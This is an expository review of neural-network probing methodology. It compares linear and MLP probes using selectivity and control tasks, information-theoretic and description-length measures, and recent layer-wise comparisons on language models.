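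| Source language and input | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, words | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| German, characters | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| French, words | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| French, characters | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Czech, words | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| Czech, characters | 78.3 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

Belinkov and colleagues conclude that layer 1 is always the best. The last row appears to contradict them, but its last two numbers are probably swapped, because the paper elsewhere gives 79.1% for the top layer of the same Czech network.

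The first row is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on the order of the layers. Elsewhere, the paper gives the German layer 2 score more precisely as 93.54%, so layer 1 leads by at most about 30 words in a test set of about 25,000. Retraining the probe from a different random start could plausibly reverse that lead. In four of the five reliable rows, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.6 points or less. The gain from layer 0 to layer 1 is less likely to reverse, at 2.5 points or more in German and French, though it is only 0.7 points in word-based Czech.

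The third trend concerns the language the network translates into. German representations gave 93.5% when the network translated into English, 92.7% when it translated into Arabic and 89.3% when it only reproduced the German sentence. The Czech figures were 75.7%, 75.2% and 71.8%. The higher figures for English than for Arabic surprised Belinkov and colleagues, because English has little morphology and might be expected to teach a network less about word structure. In both German and Czech, however, English and Arabic differed by less than one point, while translating gave figures around four points higher than copying.

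The phrase "similar trends" could mean that the linear probe reproduced the advantage of characters in Arabic, or that it also reproduced the order of layers 1 and 2 in German. The first result would show little about how similar the two probes are, because an MLP's gains would have to differ by more than 13 points to hide an effect of that size. The second would be either a striking match or luck.

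### How the claim travelled

Belinkov and colleagues made the remark about similar trends in their 2017 study to defend using a non-linear probe, but Dalvi and colleagues use it to defend a linear one. In principle, if two probes agree, either can stand in for the other. But Dalvi and colleagues depend more on the comparison. Belinkov and colleagues compared whole layers and networks, and a reader could accept their MLP results without any comparison to a linear probe. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to rank neurons, and they needed the comparison to justify leaving out everything that only a non-linear probe can detect.

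The finding of Qian and colleagues supports only the part of the 2017 footnote about lower linear scores, and Belinkov and colleagues may have cited it only for that. Dalvi and colleagues then cite both studies for similar trends, although Qian and colleagues report no linear trend. That leaves Belinkov and colleagues as the only source for the claim, and their evidence is a footnote without numbers.

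The group repeated the remark in a second 2017 paper, on part-of-speech and semantic tagging. Belinkov's doctoral thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* (2018), gives a slightly narrower account of the translation experiments. It reports similar trends in "a few controlled experiments", again with a reference to Qian and colleagues and again without scores.

### The linear scores that are in print

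The thesis contains one full comparison of linear and non-linear probes, in an appendix, but it concerns speech. Belinkov probed DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition network with two convolutional layers (cnn) followed by seven recurrent layers (rnn). Each probe identified the speech sound in a short slice of a recording. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the gain from adding one hidden layer to the probe.

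| Representation | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Gain from one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 31.57 | 36.64 | 38.04 | 5.07 |
| cnn1 | 39.72 | 45.99 | 47.61 | 6.27 |
| cnn2 | 14.87 | 16.86 | 17.52 | 1.99 |
| rnn1 | 21.12 | 23.19 | 23.71 | 2.07 |
| rnn2 | 24.18 | 27.22 | 28.02 | 3.04 |
| rnn3 | 25.75 | 29.39 | 29.92 | 3.64 |
| rnn4 | 27.12 | 32.08 | 32.69 | 4.96 |
| rnn5 | 29.86 | 33.67 | 34.02 | 3.81 |
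| rnn6 | 24.54 | 26.96 | 28.01 | 2.42 |
| rnn7 | 19.18 | 21.57 | 21.94 | 2.39 |

The three probes rank the ten conditions in almost the same order. All three do best on cnn1 and worst on cnn2, and across the recurrent layers their performance rises up to rnn5 and then falls. Only rnn2 and rnn6 change places between the linear probe and the MLPs, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 12/990, or about 0.988. With ten conditions, a match this close is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

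However, the gains range from 2.0 to 6.3 points and tend to be larger where the linear score is already high. So both probes give the same ranking, but the gaps between scores differ. For example, the improvement between rnn4 and rnn5 is 2.7 points with the linear probe and only 1.6 with the probe with one hidden layer.

The one swap fits the rule about margins. On the linear probe, rnn6 leads rnn2 by 0.36 points. The MLP with one hidden layer gains 0.62 points more on rnn2 than on rnn6, which reverses their order. These two are the only neighbours in the linear ranking less than a point apart, and all other pairs kept their order. In the translation study, most of the margins between layers 1 and 2 are below one point. Gains may vary less there, because scores above 90% leave less room for improvement, but the speech results are no reason to trust an order that depends on a few tenths of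 a point.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) finally made a linear probe, logistic regression, the main tool for the translation work in their journal article *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*. They write that a stronger classifier may raise the scores but does not typically change the relative quality of different representations, citing Qian and colleagues and the speech table from the thesis. They do not print linear and non-linear scores side by side.

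Their main findings about morphology agree with those of 2017. Character-based representations again did best, beating word-based ones by up to 14 points, and layer 1 again did better than the layers above it. This is the closest thing to a replication with a linear probe on text. However, they also changed the networks, using up to four encoder layers and far more training data. The agreement suggests that the broad findings are robust, but it doesn't show what effect the probe alone had, or whether changing only the probe would reverse the closest comparisons.

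Parts of the article repeat earlier results instead of adding new linear evidence. Its six part-of-speech scores for German and Czech with different target languages are identical to those in the 2017 study, so they almost certainly come from the MLP. Its significance tests for syntactic relations are identical to those in Belinkov's thesis, where most of the experiments used a probe with one hidden layer. A reader who compared these results with the earlier ones would find perfect agreement between "linear" and non-linear probes, but only because the article repeats the earlier numbers.

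### Which version the sources support

Linear and non-linear probes are not equally accurate in the sources. Qian and colleagues found that the non-linear probe did better in every language, Belinkov and colleagues found that the linear probe was less accurate overall, and in the speech table the linear probe does worse on all ten representations.

They support the claim that linear and non-linear probes rank conditions in the same order when the conditions differ by a comfortable margin. The speech table is good evidence for this, though it covers only one network and one property. For text, the evidence is a footnote and the broad agreement between the 2017 and 2019 studies. All of this evidence comes from word vectors, recurrent networks and a speech recogniser, not from transformers such as BERT, to which researchers later applied LCA. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons on transformers are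 therefore more relevant to current models.

No one in this chain of citations tested whether linear and non-linear probes rank neurons the same way. Dalvi and colleagues limit their remark to performance and do not claim that the rankings match. Durrani and colleagues' 2022 study of salient neurons cites this line of work for the interpretability of linear probes, not for the claim of similar trends.

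## Probe capacity and the dispute over how powerful a probe should be

An MLP probe's lead over a linear probe may come partly from memorised labels rather than from information in the network. Memorisation can also distort trends across layers. If labels are easier to memorise from some layers than from others, those layers' scores rise more, which may change how the layers rank.

### Memorising a label for each word

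Linguists distinguish word types from word tokens. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. A probe can do well on many word-level tasks by learning one label per type.

Suppose a network represents four word types with two neurons: "cat" as (0, 0), "run" as (0, 1), "red" as (1, 0) and "the" as (1, 1). A researcher labels each word X or Y by coin toss, so the network cannot have learned the labels. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and a linear probe can fit 14 of them exactly. The other two give "cat" and "the" one label and "run" and "red" the other, which is the two-neuron pattern from earlier. A linear probe gets at most three of the four words right on these two labellings, while a probe with two hidden units can fit all 16.

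If the four words are equally common, the best linear probe therefore averages (14 × 100% + 2 × 75%) / 16 = 96.9% on coin-toss labels, and the MLP averages 100%. Testing on new sentences does not expose the problem, because they contain the same words and the probes only need representations that identify the word.

With two labels and d neurons, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of at most d + 1 word types. An MLP can do this for more word types, and its limit rises with the size of its hidden layers. Real vocabularies are much larger than d + 1 types, which limits linear probes more than MLPs.

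Memorising helps with real labels too, which is why the most-frequent-tag baseline is so high.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang turned random labelling into a test of the probe. Let V be the set of word types and Y the set of labels in the real task. For each type v in V, they draw one label C(v) from Y at random, before any training. For a sentence with the words x₁ to x_T, the control task has the labels

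f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = C(x₁), …, C(x_T)

Every occurrence of "dog" gets the same label, whatever the context. For part-of-speech tagging, they draw the labels in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text, so that a common tag is also common in the control task. They then train the same kind of probe on the same representation twice, once with each set of labels, and compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

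Even a probe that memorises every training label can only guess the labels of words it has never seen. If 97% of the test tokens are words that appear in the training data and guesses are right 10% of the time, the highest expected control accuracy is 97% + 0.1 × 3% = 97.3%.

Their other task is dependency edge prediction, which means finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the cat saw the dog", "cat" depends on "saw". The answer is a position in the sentence, so the control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, choose the first word, or choose the last word.

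Selectivity compares two scores but does not measure how much of either comes from memorisation. A probe that could memorise random labels may still have solved the real task by using grammatical information in the representation. When selectivity is low, the researcher cannot rule out memorisation from the score alone.

### Linear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above its word vectors. They trained probes on 39,832 sentences labelled from a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points. Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the accuracies because of rounding.

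| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

A rank-10 linear probe reduces the representation to ten weighted sums and then computes the label scores from them, with no ReLU in between.

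Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to a linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task, which uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's extra capacity may explain its small gain on the real task. But the linear probe also got 71.2% of the random labels right, so linear probes can memorise too. The size of the hidden layer also affects memorisation. Cutting it from 1,000 units to ten lowered the MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 12.2 points on the control task.

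They also tested other ways of restraining the probes. Training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, an L2 penalty on the weights, worked only at some strengths. Dropout, which sets random inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time but did little to make MLPs more selective. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe from 4.5 to 4.1, although it raised the linear probe's from 26.0 to 29.8. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech tagging but helped the MLPs on dependency edges.

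The case for MLPs is stronger on dependency edges. The simplest probe, a bilinear one, scores a pair of words by multiplying their two representations together through a table of weights. It found 89.0% of the edges, compared with 92.3% for an MLP with one hidden layer and 93.9% for one with two. All three did nearly as well or better on the control task, at 82.4%, 93.0% and 92.0%. But after Hewitt and Liang chose settings that favour selectivity, the MLP with two hidden layers still found more edges than the bilinear probe, 92.8% against 91.0%. They conclude that a bilinear probe misses some of the syntactic information in ELMo, so memorisation probably does not explain the whole gain.

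Probes with nearly equal accuracy also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part-of-speech tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases, but worse at singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, which they often labelled as plural. Hewitt and Liang guess that an MLP can combine a sign that a word is plural with a separate sign that it is a name. If so, the two kinds of probe use the representation differently despite their similar accuracy.

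### Accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently

In their introduction, Hewitt and Liang repeat the claim that complex probes show similar trends to simple ones, citing the same 2016 and 2017 studies as Dalvi and colleagues. They also report linear and MLP scores for the same representations of text, which those studies did not. The table compares part-of-speech tagging scores for ELMo's two layers and a random network, which passes ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent layer. The MLP has one hidden layer.

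| Representation | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 96.3 | 97.1 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.6 points in accuracy but trails it by 5.4 points in selectivity. With an MLP probe, it leads by 0.3 points and trails by 4.3. With either probe, the choice of layer depends on the measure, so a claim of "similar trends" has to specify one. Belinkov makes the same point in his review, calling the evidence for similar trends somewhat anecdotal and warning that rankings may flip under selectivity.

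The two probes give different orderings in one accuracy comparison, between layer 2 and the random network. Layer 2 scores 0.3 points higher than the random network with the linear probe, but 0.1 points lower with the MLP. The rule about margins explains the reversal. Switching to the MLP adds 0.8 points for the random network and 0.4 for layer 2, and the difference of 0.4 is larger than the linear margin of 0.3. Although the gaps are tiny, a researcher who used only the MLP might conclude that training had taught layer 2 nothing about parts of speech.

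On dependency edges, the bilinear and MLP probes rank the three representations in the same order by accuracy, with layer 1 first and the random network last. Their selectivity rankings differ. The bilinear probe is slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7, against 6.2 on layer 2), while the MLP is more selective on layer 2 (1.4, against −1.0 on layer 1). The bilinear result is an exception to Hewitt and Liang's statement that layer 2 is more selective for all probes.

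They explain the part-of-speech results by arguing that probes use word identity to predict tags, and that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. The linear probe's control accuracy (its accuracy minus its selectivity) is consistent with this, falling from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2. Selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2 because control accuracy drops by 6.0 points while part-of-speech accuracy drops by only 0.6. Almost all of the difference in selectivity therefore reflects how hard it is to identify words from each layer. This is a good reason to distrust the accuracy comparison, but it does not show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

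In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) addressed this by giving every linear probe ELMo's word vectors in addition to the layer under study, then subtracting what a probe could do with the word vectors alone. This keeps a layer's score from depending on how easy it makes words to identify. Measured in bits of information about 17 part-of-speech tags, layer 1's lead over layer 2 shrank from 0.04 (0.20 against 0.16) to 0.02 (0.22 against 0.20). On a finer set of tags, it shrank from 0.04 to 0.01. Accuracy had therefore exaggerated layer 1's advantage but ranked the two layers correctly, while selectivity had ranked them in the wrong order, at least for linear probes.

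### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restraining probes. They take the goal of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains for an ideal predictor that has the representation. Nobody has the ideal predictor, so researchers use a trained probe. Its average loss on new data, the cross-entropy, is

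probe's loss = H(T | R) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so H(T) minus the probe's loss can never exceed the mutual information. It is a lower bound, and it gets closer to the true value as the probe improves.

For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimate the entropy of the tags, H(T), at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the representation contains at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would give a bound of 3.11 bits, which is also correct but less informative. On this view, a researcher should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, even if it memorises which tags go with which words. Memorised links can work on new sentences only if the representation identifies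 the words, and a word's identity is real information about its tag.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. A control task gives "love" the same random label everywhere, whereas in real text the word can be a noun or a verb, so the control task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. Its ideal solution is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is an important part of knowing a language. For the ELMo comparison, where layer 2 had no advantage with an MLP probe, they would use an even more powerful probe. They say the linear probe's result shows only that the information may be more accessible.

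Their argument has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality states that, for any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

As with the layers of ResNet-50, processing cannot add information, because anyone who has R can compute c(R) and use it. BERT's representations therefore cannot contain more information about a tag than the sentence S does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT never produces exactly the same representation for two different words or contexts. This is plausible, since exact matches between long lists of numbers are extremely unlikely. In that case some function recovers the sentence from the representation, and the inequality also holds in the other direction. The two quantities must be equal:

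I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

The same reasoning applies to any layer that keeps its inputs distinct, including the layers of a network with random weights. Measured by mutual information, such layers all tie. If a probe's loss nevertheless differs between layers a and b, the difference is

loss on a − loss on b = KL on a − KL on b

because the other term is the same for both. The trend across layers then consists entirely of how closely the probe approximates the ideal predictor on each layer. With an ideal probe there would be no trend at all. Linear and non-linear probes can therefore show similar trends only while the non-linear probe is limited in power or training data. Hewitt and Liang's figures hint at this flattening, since the three part-of-speech accuracies span 0.9 points with the linear probe and 0.3 with the MLP. It need not start with the first hidden layer, though. In the speech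 results from Belinkov's thesis, a hidden layer tended to add more where the linear score was already high.

Pimentel and colleagues accept most of this. They write that a perfect probe would provide insight into language but not into the representations, and they call for research on how easily information can be extracted. Their experiments also show that real probes are far from perfect. For each of eleven languages, they trained 50 MLPs on multilingual BERT and kept the best, then did the same with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information about the tag than the word itself does. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower than for fastText in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, by at most 12% of the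 initial uncertainty.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equations to defend Hewitt and Liang. A low loss can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence, so they consider it valid to distinguish an informative representation from a probe that has learned the task. They also compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which keeps the real labels and replaces the representation with a simpler one. In theory the two criteria have almost the same error, but across more than 10,000 probe settings their rank correlation was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion correlate just as weakly. But such weak correlations probably mean that none of these criteria can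 reliably replace another when choosing a probe.

### Why success with a powerful probe is weaker evidence

In recent online discussions, researchers who study language models have again argued for simple probes. They argue that the more a probe can compute by itself, the less evidence its success provides about what the network has computed.

Linear and MLP probes can show different trends across layers even when both work correctly. Suppose an early layer contains two neurons, and a later layer contains a third that is on when exactly one of those two is on. An MLP probe can predict whether exactly one is on from the early layer, because it can compute this from the two neurons. A linear probe can predict it only from the later layer, after the network has computed it. The MLP probe's accuracy is therefore high throughout, while the linear probe's accuracy jumps at the later layer.

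Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer has already computed a property or contains only the ingredients for it. In a made-up example, a linear probe succeeds on 80% of layers that have computed the property and 10% of layers that have only the ingredients. An MLP probe succeeds on 95% and 70%. Success with the linear probe multiplies the odds that the layer has computed the property by 80/10 = 8, while success with the MLP multiplies them by 95/70, or about 1.4. Failure multiplies the odds by 20/90, or about 0.22, for the linear probe and by 5/30, or about 0.17, for the MLP, so failure is slightly more informative with the MLP.

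This argument holds only when a network stores the properties it computes in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Otherwise, a linear probe will miss properties that the network has computed.

### Taking effort into account

The two sides disagree mostly because they want to know different things. Selectivity compares how well a probe does on real labels and on arbitrary ones. Mutual information is the amount that an ideal predictor could learn about a property from the representation. Neither directly measures how hard the property is to extract, but researchers have proposed several measures that come closer.

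| Approach | Question |
|---|---|
| Description length | How much data, or how complex a probe, does it take to predict the labels well? |
| Accuracy–complexity curve | What is the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity? |
| Usable information | How well can the best probe in a chosen family predict the property? |
| DirectProbe | How are the labels arranged in the representation, before anyone chooses a classifier? |

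In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine two people who both have the representations, but only one has the labels. Description length is the number of bits that person must send so that the other can reconstruct every label. If the representations make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough.

The online code sends the labels in blocks. Suppose there are 100 words and four possible labels. The first ten labels take log₂ 4 = 2 bits each, or 20 bits. Both people then train the same probe on those ten words and use its predictions to shorten the rest of the message. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 labels take about 14 bits and the total is 34. If the probe learns nothing from the first ten examples,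 the other 90 labels take 2 bits each and the total is 200. In real experiments, researchers retrain the probe after every block, so a property that takes many examples to learn has a long code even if the final accuracy is high.

The variational code includes the probe itself. The sender transmits the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision, and then the labels that the probe fails to predict with confidence. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes many precise weights, which makes the code long.

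Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the value for the real task, then the value for the control task. Code lengths are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| Representation | Accuracy | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

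On the word vectors, the MLP was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. The variational method also removes hidden units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2, in agreement with conditional probing but not with selectivity. It was also more stable than accuracy, giving the same order for all five random seeds. The MLP's accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Retraining a probe can therefore reverse an accuracy gap of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the German layers in the 2017 translation study.

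Voita and Titov also report that their two codes agree and that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task. In their figures, however, the online code slightly favours layer 2 on two tasks, labelling named entities and classifying the relation between two nouns, while the variational code favours layer 1. They also found that description length was stable across ten probe settings, but all ten were MLPs, so this doesn't show that a linear probe would rank the layers the same way. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, a researcher who measures description length still has to choose a family of probes. Researchers continue to use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

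### Accuracy at every level of complexity

A researcher can plot probes' accuracy against their complexity instead of merging the two into one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train many probes on each representation and discard any probe if another is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose a probe's complexity is the share of shuffled labels it can memorise. Three probes have complexities of 20%, 40% and 60%, and score 90%, 95% and 94% on the real task. The third probe is more complex and less accurate than the second, so it drops out. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises the representation.

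They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. To compare linear probes with MLPs, they shuffled the labels of the training tokens and recorded how many each probe could still fit. Unlike a control task, this method can give tokens of the same word different labels, and it measures accuracy on the training data.

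Changing a probe's complexity can reverse the ranking of two representations only if their curves cross. This happened in English part-of-speech tagging, where vectors that encode only the identity of the word did best with the simplest probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best with more complex ones. All of these probes were linear, so capacity can change a trend without any non-linearity. Differences between linear and MLP probes may therefore be partly due to capacity.

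The same result is a reason not to prefer simple probes on principle. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, word-identity vectors and fastText beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Taken at face value, this would mean that BERT provides no useful information for the task beyond the identity of each word.

*Pareto Probing* argues that common probing tasks are too easy. In English part-of-speech tagging, a table that looks up each word's tag in the training data scores 86%, and linear probes do almost as well as MLPs on both tagging and dependency labelling. The paper recommends full dependency parsing, in which the probe must reconstruct the sentence's grammatical tree. On that task, the area under the English curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it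 scored 0.25 against fastText's 0.27. If an MLP can add so little on part-of-speech tagging, agreement between linear and non-linear probes on that task is weak evidence that they would agree on a harder one.

### Choosing the family of probes

Usable information depends on the family of probes that a researcher allows. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader without that power. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, so the position of Pimentel and colleagues is the special case of an unlimited probe.

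A larger family of probes never leaves more uncertainty than a smaller family it contains, because its best member is at least as good. An MLP wide enough to reproduce any linear probe can therefore extract at least as much usable information from every layer. The theory does not guarantee that the increase is equal across layers, as it would have to be for the trends to be identical. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, so in their view a linear probe and an MLP differ in more than the compute they need.

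One way to choose the family is to copy the part of the network that uses the representation. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same form as an attention head, the component a transformer uses to combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical tree, and their probe extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT. A more restricted version extracted only 23 bits. But when they used the weights of BERT's own attention heads, none produced anything close to a grammatical tree. The probe therefore measures how much such a component could extract, which may be far more than the network does extract. The principle supports using linear probes at the final layer of a network that ends in a table of weights and a softmax, but it gives no general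 reason to prefer them in the middle layers.

### Studying the arrangement of labels directly

In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) try to avoid choosing a classifier. They treat each training example as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Every point starts as its own cluster. Their algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that have the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster of another label. It checks for overlap using each cluster's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the cluster's points.

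If the algorithm ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. More clusters than labels suggest that separating the labels requires non-linear boundaries. On a part-of-speech task with 17 labels, BERT-base ended with 17 clusters and RoBERTa-large with 1,487. The second figure overstates how non-linear the boundaries need to be, because a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples. The algorithm merges clusters greedily and keeps some that may be noise, so a few awkwardly placed points can produce many clusters. A classifier that separates the training examples may also predict poorly on new ones. Zhou and Srikumar found that the most accurate classifier was not always linear, even where a linear one fitted the training data perfectly.

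DirectProbe also measures the gaps between clusters. For five tasks, Zhou and Srikumar computed the smallest gap between clusters with different labels at each of BERT-base's twelve layers. They compared it with the accuracy of the best classifier they found among linear models and neural networks with up to two layers. Both measures tended to rise through the lower layers and fall towards the top, though the match is loose. The method involves choices, such as how to measure distance, but the gaps do not depend on how well any one probe trained, so the rise and fall across BERT's layers is probably not just a by-product of the probe.

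## Direct comparisons in recent models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained a linear probe and an MLP on the layers of 25 language models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, covering six languages. They probed for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexical identity, which is the dictionary word behind the form ("walk" and "walked" have the same identity). The linear probe was a ridge regression, which minimises squared error with an L2 penalty, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units.

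The accuracy curves have much the same shape with both probes. Accuracy on inflection stays high throughout the layers. The linear probe gets more than 90% right at most depths in five of the languages and around 80–90% in Turkish, and the MLP follows the same pattern. Accuracy on word identity starts high and falls in later layers. The linear probe's accuracy drops from 95% to 25% in Turkish but stays at 60–80% in the later layers in Russian and Chinese. The MLP's accuracy also drops, though it stays slightly above the linear probe's at most depths.

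### The linear separability gap

To check whether the MLP's extra accuracy comes from the network, Li and Subramani compare the two probes' selectivity, the accuracy lost when random labels replace the real ones:

linear separability gap = MLP selectivity − linear selectivity

The same quantity can be written as

gap = (MLP's lead on the real labels) − (MLP's lead on the random labels)

On average, the MLP had lower selectivity than the linear probe for both word identity and inflection. For word identity, its selectivity was consistently lower even though it was more accurate, so its lead in accuracy must have been larger on random labels than on real ones. The difference varied more for inflection. Some models gave nearly the same selectivity with both probes, and others gave much higher selectivity with the linear probe.

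In this study, either probe would show that information about inflection stays level across layers while information about word identity declines, so the two agree on the order of layers. But the effect of changing the probe depends on the property and the model, and for word identity the more accurate probe is less selective. The two probes would therefore give different estimates of how much information a layer holds, even when they agree on which layer holds more.

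Li and Subramani also conclude that word identity becomes increasingly non-linear deeper in the network. Their results show only that a linear probe recovers it less accurately in deeper layers. If the information had simply changed into a non-linear form, a good enough MLP would have kept its accuracy, but theirs lost almost as much accuracy as the linear probe did. Their MLP is a limited test, though, because it has to represent the whole vocabulary with 64 hidden units.

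Selectivity is also hard to interpret for word identity, where it was close to zero at every depth. A word's form nearly determines its dictionary word, so the real task, like the control task, is mostly a lookup, and a probe will do about equally well on both whatever the network has learned. This is less of a problem for inflection, where selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6.

Li and Subramani cite one other comparison on morphology with the same outcome. Dang, Raviv and Galke (2025) found that linear classifiers did as well as MLPs on two multilingual models, mT5 and ByT5.

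### The order of models and languages

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes and one-hidden-layer MLPs to identify which of five languages a sentence is in. Both types of probe used the same training settings and the final token's activations from all 268 layers of six models. The table gives their accuracies in percent, averaged over layers and languages. Because of rounding, some gains are off by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores.

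| Model | Linear | MLP | MLP's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 96.0 | −0.2 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 95.5 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.2 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| OpenR1-7B | 94.0 | 93.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.9 | 93.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 4.5 |

Both probes rank the six models in the same order, although some adjacent models score less than a point apart. Two unrelated rankings of six models would match only once in 720 times, so this is good evidence that linear and non-linear probes rank models in the same order.

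The MLP probe was about 0.6 points more accurate than the linear probe on average, which Kim and Lee take as a sign that language identity is almost fully linear. But that gain comes entirely from GPT-OSS-20B, where the MLP did better on all five languages and raised accuracy on Chinese from 71.6% to 80.1%. In the other five models, the two probes were about equally accurate, with the MLP scoring 0.1 points lower on average.

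The order of languages within a model is less stable. In Qwen2.5-7B, French ranks second of five with the linear probe and last with the MLP. But the MLP's scores for the bottom four languages are all between 93.7% and 93.9%, so their order means little.

Most of these scores are close to 100%. Kim and Lee give an overall linear accuracy of 99.8%, which does not match the averages in their table. Part of the difference probably comes from layer 0, the final token's vector before any processing, where accuracy is close to the 20% expected from guessing. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy jumps to 99.8% at layer 1 and is the same at the last layer. This jump is the study's most prominent trend across layers, but almost any probe would show it, because at layer 0 the final token carries no information about the rest of the sentence and is often just a full stop.

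Yang and colleagues, whose preliminary MLP check was mentioned earlier as a defence of linear probes, tested a property on which linear and non-linear probes were more likely to give different results. Their texts describe a series of left and right turns in a room, and the probe must predict which of four directions the viewpoint faces. With a linear probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on images as well as text, scored higher than LLaMA2-7B. Its accuracy rose through layers 1 to 20 and fell through layers 21 to 28. Using MLPs instead raised both models' scores, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed ahead and its accuracy still rose and fell over the same layers.

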